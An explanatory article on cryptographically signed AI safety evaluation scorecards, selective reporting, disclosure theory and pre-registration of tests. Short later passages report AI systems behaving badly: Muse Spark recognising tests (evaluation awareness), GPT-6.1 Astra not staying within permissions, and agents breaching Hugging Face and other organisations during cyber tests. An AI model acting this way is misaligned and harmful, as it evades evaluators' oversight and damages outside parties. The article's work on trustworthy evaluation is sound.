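# Signed and hash-stamped AI safety evaluation results, and the publication of known gaps

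## What a signed evaluation scorecard is and what it is meant to prove

An AI safety evaluation is a test of an AI system for dangerous or unwanted behaviour, with fixed tasks, a procedure for running them and a scoring rule. Developers run these tests before and after releasing a model, and publish results in model documentation, research papers and company blogs. A scorecard is the published record of one or more results, with the details needed to interpret them. In a signed scorecard, the developer or an outside evaluator adds short cryptographic fingerprints of the files behind the results and a digital signature over the whole record. A careful scorecard also lists known gaps, which are limits of the evaluation such as a test that nobody ran or a score that the evaluators doubt.

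Signed scorecards are a response to the difficulty of verifying a reported score. If a developer states only that its new model refuses 82% of harmful requests, a reader cannot tell which version of the model the developer tested, whether it ran the test once or twenty times, or whether anyone ran the test at all. Nor can a reader identify a fabricated score by looking at it. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) print two tables of results for a text classifier, invite the reader to pick the genuine one, and then disclose that both are invented. They are writing about academic papers, whose referees have no time to re-run experiments, but readers of safety scores are no better able to check the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as easy to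 introduce but as providing very little confidence on their own.

Public evaluation reports usually omit at least some of the settings needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 reported results on 5,816 models and checked them for these settings. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark (a standard test) and metric. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark on which both the developer and an outside party had reported, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the outside parties' entries included 16.6% of them on average. Only one party had reported on 98.2% of all pairs, so there was no second score to compare. Results reported only by the developer were much rarer among safety benchmarks (0.8%) than among tests of AI agents (15.1%). These counts cover only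 public information, and developers may well have the missing settings in their own files.

### The parts of a scorecard

A hypothetical developer tests one snapshot of its model, meaning one exact version with fixed weights (the numbers produced by training that determine the model's behaviour). The developer sends the snapshot 500 harmful requests, counts 410 refusals and reports a refusal rate of 82%. Its scorecard has nine parts.

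| Part | In the example |
|---|---|
| Model | The snapshot, identified by a fingerprint of its weight files |
| Test set | The 500 requests, word for word |
| Harness | The software that sends each request, supplies any standing instructions and tools, and handles retries |
| Settings | How much randomness the model has in choosing words, how long a reply may be, how many attempts each request gets |
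| Outputs | The 500 replies, each beside its request and its score |
| Scoring rule | The instructions by which a person or another model decides what counts as a refusal |
| Result | 410 of 500, or 82% |
| Signature | A value that the developer computes from the record with a private key |
| Gaps | For instance, no requests in languages other than English, and no user who keeps asking after a refusal |

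Each part can change the result. If the harness sends every request ten times and the scoring rule counts a refusal only when all ten replies refuse, the same snapshot may score far below 82% on the same requests. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI therefore wants a controlled comparison of two systems to state the tasks, tools, scoring method, harness, budget and known limitations. The record should include the gaps for a similar reason. *Evaluation Cards*, the EvalEval Coalition's public website for the project by Reuel and colleagues, lists "Gaps are data" among its principles and displays undisclosed fields beside disclosed ones.

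### What a hash, a signature, a timestamp and a transparency log do

A hash function turns a file of any size, from a one-line result to the full weights of a large model, into a short string of fixed length called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Anyone who runs the same function on the same file gets the same digest.

A digest is useful as a fingerprint because it is hard to find another file that matches it. A fingerprint made by adding up digits would catch a change from 82% to 88%, since the sums are 10 and 16, but it would miss a change from 82% to 91%, since both sums are 10. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page by the US standards agency, lists three properties that rule this out in an approved function. First, nobody can feasibly find a second input that matches the digest of a given file, which stops an outsider from forging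 a substitute. Second, nobody can feasibly find any two inputs with the same digest, which stops the developer from preparing an 82% and an 88% scorecard that share a digest and swapping them later. Third, nobody can feasibly work back from a digest to an input, although someone may still be able to guess the contents of a short file with few possibilities.

If someone changes 82 to 88 in the scorecard file and nothing else, SHA-256 will, in all likelihood, give a digest with no visible resemblance to the old one. NIST states in its hash standard that any change to a message will "with a very high probability" change the digest, and that a signature check that relies on the digest will then fail. If the scorecard also includes the item-level record (the prompt, output and score for each request), the forger must make that record match the new total. A score of 88% requires 440 refusals and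 the record has 410, so the forger must rewrite 30 item scores, and perhaps 30 replies.

A digest alone gives little protection if it sits on the same web page as the file, because whoever edits the file can recompute the digest and replace that too. A digital signature prevents this. The developer signs the digest with a private key, which it keeps secret, and publishes a matching public key that any reader can use to check the signature. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, the check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. An outsider who changes 82 to 88 cannot produce a valid signature for the new file. The signature also binds the developer. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* describes how the recipient can show it to a third party as evidence of who made it, a property known as non-repudiation.

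The developer can still sign twice. It might sign the 82% scorecard in March, then sign an 88% version in April and date it March. A trusted timestamp exposes the false date. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) describes a protocol in which the developer sends an independent service only the digest, not the scorecard itself. The service adds the time and signs the two together. The resulting token shows that the file existed before that time, but not when the developer ran the test or how much earlier it wrote the file.

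Timestamps do not help a reader who sees only the April file and does not know that a March file existed. Transparency logs address this problem. They are public lists to which an operator can add entries, but whose existing entries nobody can remove or alter unnoticed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), published in June 2026 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, describes a general design. An issuer submits a signed statement, and the log operator checks that it meets the log's entry rules, adds it, and returns a signed receipt that readers can verify offline. Anyone with access to the log can list everything that an issuer has registered. If the developer registered its March scorecard, readers can still see the 82% alongside the 88%. The operator could in principle show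 different lists to different readers, so the design lets auditors check that all receipts come from one consistent sequence.

Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency holds a dishonest issuer accountable but does not prevent the dishonesty. If a developer writes a false score of 88 into the file before the first signature, the file still passes all of these checks.

### Five properties that readers confuse

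People tend to call a signed result "verified", a word that can refer to at least five different properties. In practice, a result can have some of these properties without the others, and cryptography helps much more with some than with others.

| Property | Question in the example | What a hash or signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Is this the record that the developer signed? | A nearly complete answer, while the private key stays secret |
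| Provenance | Did this snapshot, in this harness, produce the 410 refusals? | The signer's identity and the exact files that the signer names, without proof of the run |
| Reproducibility | Would another team that repeats the test get about 82%? | A check that the other team has the same files, if it can obtain them |
| Completeness | Are there other runs or results that the developer left out? | Nothing about files outside the record |
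| Validity | Does 82% measure how the model handles harmful requests in use? | Nothing |

People most often overestimate what a signature proves about provenance. The developer could type 410 into a result file, have another model write 500 plausible replies, hash everything and sign it. Proving provenance requires an attestation, a signed statement from a source the developer cannot control that links the result to the model, code and data that produced it. Keita and Homan treat the link between a number and an executed run as a separate property, "experiment nonrepudiation", and use "provenance" only for the origin of data and code. They want a separate program to observe the run and an independent service to hold the signing key. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a hardware-based trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that can prove which program it ran, to sign a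 statement that binds the hash of the input to the hash of the output.

Results that can be checked for alteration but not reproduced are easy to find. *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026) includes SHA-256 digests of 41 result files, so anyone who later obtains a file can check whether it matches the original byte for byte. The paper deliberately omits the method, architecture and configuration, and the files are available only under a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the work, and the digests are not evidence for the claim in the title.

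Suppose that the developer in the example tried five sets of standing instructions, measured refusal rates of 64, 71, 75, 79 and 82%, and signed and registered only the last. The hash, signature and log entry would all be valid, but readers would still get a misleading picture. Researchers call this selective reporting. Readers can use the log to gather every registered statement about the same model, but they can't use it to find runs that the developer never registered. Keita and Homan's observer program narrows this gap by counting every run that starts under it, including failed and interrupted ones, though they concede that runs outside the observer stay invisible. Cryptography can therefore settle almost completely whether someone altered the 82%, but it can do little to show whether someone withheld a 64% unless outsiders know beforehand which results to expect.

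A hash also cannot show that a score is valid. A scoring rule might count a reply as a refusal whenever it contains the words "I can't help with that", even if the model goes on to give the harmful instructions. If that happened in 60 of the 410 cases counted as refusals, the true rate would be 350 of 500, or 70%, but the signature on the 82% would still verify. Keita and Homan make the same point about their own tool, which confirms that a run took place but not that it was well designed. Publishing the outputs and the scoring rule helps because readers can then find the 60 cases, and they can use the hash to confirm that these are the replies the developer signed.

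### Where the practice comes from

Signed scorecards join two older habits, one from software security and one from scientific documentation.

Software publishers have long signed their programs so that users can identify the producer and detect tampering. Some also make their builds reproducible, meaning that anyone who uses the same tools to turn the same source code into a program file gets an identical file, bit for bit. Outsiders can then build the program themselves and compare digests to check that the published file matches the source.

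An evaluation resembles a software build in that it has a fixed procedure and inputs that a developer can list and hash in a manifest. But a model's output usually involves some randomness, and Keita and Homan note that even the hardware keeps the outputs of AI agents from being identical bit for bit. If a second team repeats the 500-request test and counts 407 refusals, its output file will have a different hash although its result agrees closely with the first. The teams can compare digests to confirm that they started from the same files, but they need statistics to judge whether their results agree. Volunteers can also rebuild an open-source program, whereas hardly anyone could retrain a large model from its data, so the hash of a snapshot identifies the weights without showing how the developer made them. Identifying the weights is still useful, since a developer can change the weights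 behind a product name without changing the name.

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short standard descriptions of a model's characteristics, in 2019, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a reproducibility checklist for authors in 2021. Neither format included a way to check what authors disclosed. Keita and Homan point out that an author who made up the results can tick "yes" on every line. They also cite a 2018 survey of 400 papers at two AI conferences, in which no paper documented everything needed to repeat the work. *Audit Cards* (2025) focused on the evaluation rather than the system, and asked evaluators to report how they conducted the test as well as what they found.

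Current evaluation software mostly lacks tamper-proof records. Google and partners released version 1.0 of a library for signing model files in April 2025, and planned to extend such records to model cards and evaluation results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents. Its reports are unsigned files that anyone along the chain could edit, and the paper lists hashing and signatures as future work. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them cryptographically signs its results. Ansari puts verifiable evaluation results in a category that usually means five to ten more years of research. That looks pessimistic for the simpler forms, because Keita and Homan already run a public service that signs records of observed runs. However, their software cannot withstand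 a developer who tampers with the operating system it runs on, and a developer testing its own model controls that operating system.

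## Why weak results are left out

The developer that tried five sets of standing instructions and signed only the 82% result may not have meant to deceive anyone. The 82% may have come from the instructions it planned to ship, and the other four results from drafts. But many people in the company have reasons to prefer the higher number, and few have a reason to insist on reporting the lower ones.

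### What a developer stands to lose

Buyers compare models by their published scores. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that a laboratory gains recognition, downloads, citations and public trust by beating the best existing score. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 100 critical studies of benchmarks and found that commercial and competitive pressure shapes benchmarking as a whole. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark. A company raising money has a similar reason to show investors its best scores.

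Deadlines, legal risk and competition also discourage developers from publishing weak results. A developer that gets a weak result a week before launch can delay the release, explain the result or leave it for a later report, and the last option involves no delay or extra work that week. A published weakness may also give a future plaintiff or regulator evidence of what the developer knew and when. A developer that publishes twelve results, three of them poor, may look worse than a rival that publishes none.

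The result a developer wants depends on the kind of test. On an ordinary capability benchmark, a high score helps to sell the model. A safeguard test checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, so the developer wants a high refusal rate. A dangerous-capability test checks whether the model could help someone do things like build a biological weapon or break into a network. The developer wants a low score on this test, because a high one may oblige it to add safeguards or postpone the release. Meta's launch of its model Muse Spark in April 2026 included results of the first two kinds. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model scored 42.8% on a hard health benchmark, beating its rivals, and that on another benchmark it refused 98% of requests that might help someone develop a bioweapon.

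More effort in testing raises a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, but in safety tests it uncovers problems. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on one attempt in ten, and attempts are independent. A test that allows one attempt gives a success rate of 10%, while a test that allows ten and counts any success gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The same arithmetic applies to a user who gets past a model's refusals one time in ten and keeps trying. A developer that allows one attempt, supplies no tools and spends little time on the instructions will get reassuring results from tests of both dangerous capabilities and refusals. It can then sign and publish every result it has without disclosing a bad one, because the bad result would have come from a harder test that it never ran.

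### How selection distorts true scores

Suppose a model's true refusal rate on a test is 90%, and the developer runs the test ten times with 200 new requests each time. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200 is 0.0212). If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the developer can expect a best score of about 93.3% without improving the model. On a dangerous-capability test with a true success rate of 10%, the lowest of ten such runs would average about 6.7%.

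Milder habits have a smaller effect of the same kind. A team might accept any score of 90% or more, but suspect a fault when the score is lower, run the test once more and keep the second result. Its published scores would then average about 90.8%. The team has only been more sceptical of low scores than of high ones, which is easy to do because weak results often do come from broken scoring software or a badly worded prompt. *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results*, an essay from the research group TAIRC, separates negative results, which are sound but unwelcome, from invalid ones, which cannot support any conclusion. The distinction is sensible, but the developer usually chooses which label applies, already knowing the score.

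Selecting among different tests can do more damage. Suppose a developer runs twelve safety evaluations. Nine average 92 and three average 60, so the average of all twelve is 84. If the developer publishes only the nine, readers see an average of 92. All nine scores are true, and their signatures verify.

Other teams can expose the best-of-ten score by repeating the test, but they can't expose the nine-of-twelve average that way. A team that repeats the first test will probably get something near 90%, and readers will learn that the 93.3% was partly luck. A team that repeats the nine published evaluations will get about 92 again, because the model does perform well on them, and it won't discover the weakness unless it knows about the other three.

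### When readers treat silence as bad news

Whether a developer gains by staying silent depends on what readers infer from the silence. In economics, Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied this problem for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. They showed that sellers will reveal even poor quality without a law that compels them, provided that sellers can withhold a result but not fake one, disclosure is free, and buyers know that the seller has a result.

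Suppose a model's result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best. If all developers kept silent, readers would assume an average result of 0.5, and any developer with more than 0.5 would gain by publishing. Readers would then realise that the silent developers all had less than 0.5, and would lower their estimate to 0.25. That would give developers above 0.25 a reason to publish too. This repeats until readers take silence to mean a result of 0, so no developer gains by hiding a better one.

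Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, dropped the assumption that buyers know a result exists. Silence then has an innocent explanation, and a developer with a weak result can hide among those that have none. Let q be the probability that the developer has a result, and t the threshold below which it stays silent. A reader who meets silence has to weigh two cases. With probability 1 − q the developer has no result, and the reader's best guess is the average, 0.5. With probability q·t the developer has a result below t, and such results average t/2. The reader's estimate after silence is therefore

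[(1 − q)/2 + q·t²/2] / [(1 − q) + q·t].

A developer whose result is exactly t does equally well by publishing or by staying silent, so this estimate must equal t. Rearranging gives

q·t²/2 + (1 − q)·t − (1 − q)/2 = 0,

with the solution t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

| Probability that the developer has a result (q) | Threshold for silence (t) | A developer with a result of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | stays silent |
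| 0.9 | 0.24 | publishes |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | publishes |
| 1 | 0 | publishes |

Because results are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the threshold equals the share of existing results that developers hide. Even if readers are 90% sure that the developer ran the test, developers hide 24% of these results.

For safety evaluations, the model implies that it is useful to know which tests took place, even without their results. If a developer has promised to test every new model for help with bioweapons, readers can treat a missing result as bad news. They cannot do this for an experiment with four draft instructions if nobody outside the company has heard of it. Pre-registration, in which the developer publishes its test plan before it knows the results, works partly by raising q. Signatures partly help to meet a different condition of the model, that the seller cannot fake a result.

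The real market also differs from the theory in ways that encourage developers to withhold results. Many customers will not notice that a result is missing, let alone draw the right conclusion from it. If disclosure creates legal exposure, a developer may stay silent even when everyone knows it has a result.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry statistical method to turn the votes into a score for each model that accounts for the strength of its opponents. The scores measure users' preferences, not safety, but researchers have documented the site's unpublished tests unusually well.

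Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 contests directly from the site in early 2025 to identify developers testing models under anonymous names. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google, and found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants at once, see all the scores and release only the variant it preferred.

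These counts are good evidence that Meta and Google had results they did not publish. The size of the advantage is much less certain, because Singh and colleagues never saw the private variants' scores. They simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and found that the best of 20 would score about 50 points more than a single entry. The paper's summary gives a larger effect of about 100 points from ten variants, which is hard to reconcile with the simulation.

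Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena rejected most of the criticism. It said its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for, and it had helped Cohere test nine. In its own analysis, the gain from selection was about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and would fall to zero as new votes arrived. One version of the simulation showed a 100-point gain, but Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this result depended entirely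 on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Arena attributed the gap between the identical copies to ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped.

The last point is correct but does not answer the criticism, since a developer that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from chance. It does suggest that the effect of luck is modest. The margins were roughly 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, two identical entries would differ by about 12 points on average, and choosing the higher would gain about 6. The larger gains must come from real differences between variants. Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, which is reasonable as long as the developer then releases the highest-scoring variant. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes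 on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on developers to supply the models.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. The April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still lets developers test several variants before release, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settles. If they release a variant they have tested, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. The new votes should remove the luck from the published score, but readers still never see the scores of variants that developers did not release. Singh and colleagues had asked for every score to be published permanently, including those of private variants. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

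### Llama 4 and the version that users did not get

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a high score on Chatbot Arena. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta's entry ranked second, but the standard version, which anyone could download, ranked 32nd when the site added it. The fall in rank probably exaggerates the difference, since The Decoder notes that the gaps between models' scores are often marginal. The site's operators published more than 2,000 contests involving the first entry, which tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

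Willison (2025), who writes a blog on language models, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, did credit the score of 1,417 to "an experimental chat version", and the entry's name on the leaderboard included "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* adds that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But Meta did not tell readers that the results came from a different version from the one they could download.

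The evidence for this omission is strong. Kahn reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had also said that he had barely worked on the company's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have known the details at first hand. A more serious accusation, that Meta trained Llama 4 on the test questions, remains unproven, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied it outright.

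A signed scorecard would have helped show that Meta tested a different model from the standard one that anyone could download, because the hashes of the two models' weights would not have matched.

### Testing snapshots until one passes

A developer can also publish every result for the model it releases and still mislead readers through its choice of that model. During training, a developer saves many snapshots and may run the same safety tests on each. If it adjusts the training whenever a test goes badly, and releases a snapshot once the results look good, then the released model will pass by construction. Critics raised this objection in 2025 against Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4. (A system card is the report on a model's testing and safeguards that a developer publishes with the model.)

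Suppose a model has a serious flaw that a test catches four times in five. If the developer tests a single snapshot, the flawed model has a 20% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten snapshots that all have the flaw and releases the first to pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The real figure would be lower, because successive snapshots resemble each other and tend to pass or fail together. If the developer also adjusts the training, it may remove the bad behaviour only in the situations that the tests cover.

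Anthropic employees who had worked on the assessment replied that this did not describe their process well. They had not trained the model to pass a fixed set of alignment tests, they had varied their methods throughout, and they had given more weight to evaluations that had played little part in training. They added that testing early snapshots helped, because a model that had learned to deceive its testers would probably have slipped up at some stage. They conceded that they had not saved any evaluation for the end, and that repeated rounds of testing and correction would eventually raise much the same problem. The objection identifies a real weakness in the method, but it does not show that Claude Opus 4 had a hidden flaw. A scorecard could help readers judge how much this weakness matters by listing how many snapshots the developer tested, their scores, and which tests were saved for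 the final snapshot.

### Late and missing system cards

Some developers publish no safety results, or publish them only after the model is in use. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared what seven developers had disclosed about dangerous-capability tests of their leading models and found large differences.

| Developer and model | Length of report | Published dangerous-capability tests |
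|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | 122 pages | Quantitative results, including more than ten evaluations on biology and chemistry |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 pages | Quantitative results |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 pages | Quantitative results |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 pages | Tests mentioned for weapons and cyberattacks, without numbers |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 pages | None |
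| xAI, Grok 3 | No model card found | None |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 pages | None |

Google said its report was brief because it regarded the current version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview, and it would publish a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. There is some sense in this, because a preview may change before the final release. But people were already using the preview and needed the results then.

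The gaps in the table do not show that any developer hid a bad result. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu may have run no dangerous-capability tests, or they may have run some and withheld the results because they disliked them. Outsiders cannot tell which, and in Dye's model this uncertainty allows weak results to stay hidden. Meta's report, however, mentions the tests, so readers know that results exist and can reasonably ask why Meta gave no numbers.

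Differences between developers' and outsiders' scores raise similar suspicions. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) complain in *GardenBench* that developers write their own model cards and can leave out failures. In their example, Google reported 71.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, in its early Gemini work, while outside researchers measured 65.22%. Google may have chosen a favourable run, or the two teams may have used different prompts or settings. A complete list of Google's runs would settle the question.

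Developers can also report a score but leave out the circumstances behind it. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI advertised its o3 model in December 2024 with a result on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, without mentioning that it had paid for the benchmark's creation. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the company that made FrontierMath, had agreed to keep their partnership quiet until the announcement. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

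### Damaging results that developers did publish

Developers do sometimes report findings that count against them. When Meta launched Muse Spark, it disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had seen in any model. Muse Spark frequently identified test scenarios as tests, which casts doubt on Meta's own favourable results, since a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it. According to Kahn, Meta also reported early evidence that this awareness affected behaviour on a small subset of its alignment tests, but did not consider this a reason to delay the release.

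In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). A company that cared only about appearances would have had reason to release the model and leave out the tests. However, the public learned of the decision from a newspaper, so the episode is better evidence that OpenAI acts on bad results than that it publishes them.

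The incident reports of that summer were more detailed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August, and the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

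These reports are valuable, but they give little evidence of how developers treat a weak result that nobody else knows about. Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack itself secret. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face's, when the subject was already in the news. Both Apollo and Meta knew about the Muse Spark finding. Disclosure theory predicts that developers will be most forthcoming in these circumstances.

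Reputation gives developers a reason to be candid when outsiders can check their results. Outsiders caught Meta over Llama 4 because anyone could obtain the standard model and test it. LeCun said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. A year later, Kahn recalled the episode when he reported Muse Spark's scores, and added that independent experts had yet to confirm them. Outsiders cannot check a dangerous-capability test this way when the model is unreleased.

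A developer that hides a result risks disclosure by its employees, who know which tests it ran. That disclosure may come late. LeCun spoke about Llama 4 as he was leaving Meta, months after the model's release.

Regulators can require a developer to say which tests it has run, so that readers don't have to guess whether a result exists. But if the requirement covered only existing results, a developer could avoid reporting bad ones by not testing. Developers have more reason to do this when more depends on the scores. Eriksson and colleagues point out that benchmarks will help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, a classification that developers may prefer to avoid. A rule against withholding results therefore has to specify which tests a developer must run and how much effort it must put into them.

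## Committing to the tests before the results are known

If a developer publishes a numbered list of its planned evaluations before running them, readers can tell when a result is missing. Suppose the developer that published only the nine good results from its twelve safety evaluations had registered all twelve in January. Readers in June would find entries 4, 7 and 11 blank and could ask why. They would also have grounds to suspect bad news, because disclosure theory predicts that readers will suspect it when they know a result exists but hasn't been published.

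### What each entry fixes

Each entry in the list of planned tests has to settle every choice that the developer could otherwise make after seeing the results. If an entry gives only a title, such as "refusal of harmful requests", the developer could try five different system prompts and report the best score.

| Field | Entry in the example | What the developer can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The snapshot that it releases, with the standing instructions that it ships | Report the best of many snapshots or drafts |
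| Test version | The file of 500 requests, identified by its digest | Drop requests that the model handles badly |
| Number of runs | One run, one reply per request | Keep the best of several runs |
| Scoring rule | The grader's instructions, the exact version of any model that grades, and the treatment of empty replies | Count doubtful replies as refusals |
| Main measure | Share of the 500 requests refused | Switch to a subset with a better score |
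| Threshold for concern | Below 80% | Decide after the run what counts as good |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 500 requests; repeat only after a software crash, and keep the failed run | Stop while the score looks good |
| Due date | 30 June | Leave the entry open for ever |

The entry should state whether the score itself or the lower end of its margin of error must meet the threshold. With 500 requests, a score of 82% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78.6%. If the threshold is 80%, the developer will want to call this a pass based on the score, while a critic will call it a failure based on the lower figure. For a dangerous-capability test, the stopping rule should also set a minimum effort. Otherwise testers who have found nothing after ten hours can stop there, although they might have succeeded in the eleventh.

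Vaccaro (2026) shows in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* how much freedom such choices give. The experiment tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an earlier number pull an estimate towards it. It used 2,430 combinations of model family, standing instructions, question content and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have picked a setup to support either conclusion. Vaccaro studies behavioural experiments, which have no standard test set. A fixed file of 500 requests leaves fewer choices, but the developer still controls the prompts, tools and retries used with it.

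Vaccaro's template for such plans also has a pilot history field for how many prompts and models the researchers tried before registering. Trying fifteen prompts first is often legitimate, but readers should know about it because the researchers may have chosen the final prompt for the result it gave. In the example, the developer would list the four earlier drafts of its standing instructions with their scores, even though the entry covers only the fifth.

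Reuel and colleagues also want a commitment before the test is built. Their reporting checklist covers whether the test's makers published a dated design beforehand, including how they would select or exclude tasks. Such a design would expose a developer that discarded the hardest requests while assembling the 500.

### Plans that have to stay secret

Some plans are unsafe to publish. A biological test may describe dangerous procedures, and a developer that publishes its 500 requests risks their ending up in the training data of the next model. It can instead commit to the text now and reveal it later:

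1. The developer writes the entry as a file, m.
2. It generates a long random value, r, of 256 bits for instance.
3. It joins the two and computes the digest c = SHA-256(r ‖ m).
4. It publishes c with a trusted timestamp.
5. After the run it releases r and m, and anyone can recompute c.

Since nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest, the developer cannot later produce a different plan that matches c.

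The random value r protects plans whose content outsiders can guess. Suppose the developer uses the same template for every release, and outsiders know everything in the file except which of 40 topics the test covers and which whole percentage, from 0 to 100, is the threshold. That leaves 40 × 101 = 4,040 possible files. Without r, an ordinary computer could hash them all in well under a second and find the one that matches the published digest. With r, an outsider would have to try each file with up to 2²⁵⁶ random values, which is computationally infeasible. Each entry needs its own random value, because if several entries shared one, revealing it for the first would let outsiders guess the rest.

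Commitments do not stop a developer from preparing several plans and revealing only one. A developer with twelve evaluations could write 4,095 plans, one for every possible selection of at least one evaluation (2¹² − 1), and get a timestamp for each. It could then run all twelve and, if nine gave good results, reveal only the plan that lists those nine. The plan would match its digest, and the timestamp would be genuine. An ordinary timestamping service returns its token only to the developer, so readers would never learn about the other 4,094 plans.

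A public log under the developer's name makes this harder, because readers can count the entries. But three sealed plans would look less suspicious than 4,095, and the developer could register some under another name. Readers therefore need a rule that allows one list per release, requires the developer to publish the number of entries, and sets a date by which it must open them all. They can treat any entry still sealed after that date as a missing result. A developer might claim to have lost the random value needed to open an entry, so it should also leave a copy of that value with someone else.

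### Public lists, deposits and changes of plan

A public list of planned tests lets anyone see which results are missing, but it may reveal unreleased products or which weaknesses worry the developer, which could help attackers. Depositing the list with a third party, such as an auditor or a government institute, avoids this. Readers then depend on the third party to notice a missing result and announce it, which it can do only if its contract does not require the developer's permission. The developer could combine the two approaches by publishing the number of entries, with a general title and due date for each, and depositing the details and their random values. An entry such as "Entry 9: biology, sealed, due 30 June" would reveal little about the test, but readers could still see in July if the result was missing.

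Plans will change, often for good reasons. If the developer finds after the run that its scoring rule counted harmful replies as refusals, it should correct the score without overwriting the old rule. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that give some people access to an AI system and compare them with others, recommends keeping a public version history, recording each deviation as it happens, and reporting both the original and revised analyses if the measure changes midway. The developer should also state in each amendment whether anyone had seen results by then. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, lists its departures from its registered plan in a separate section.

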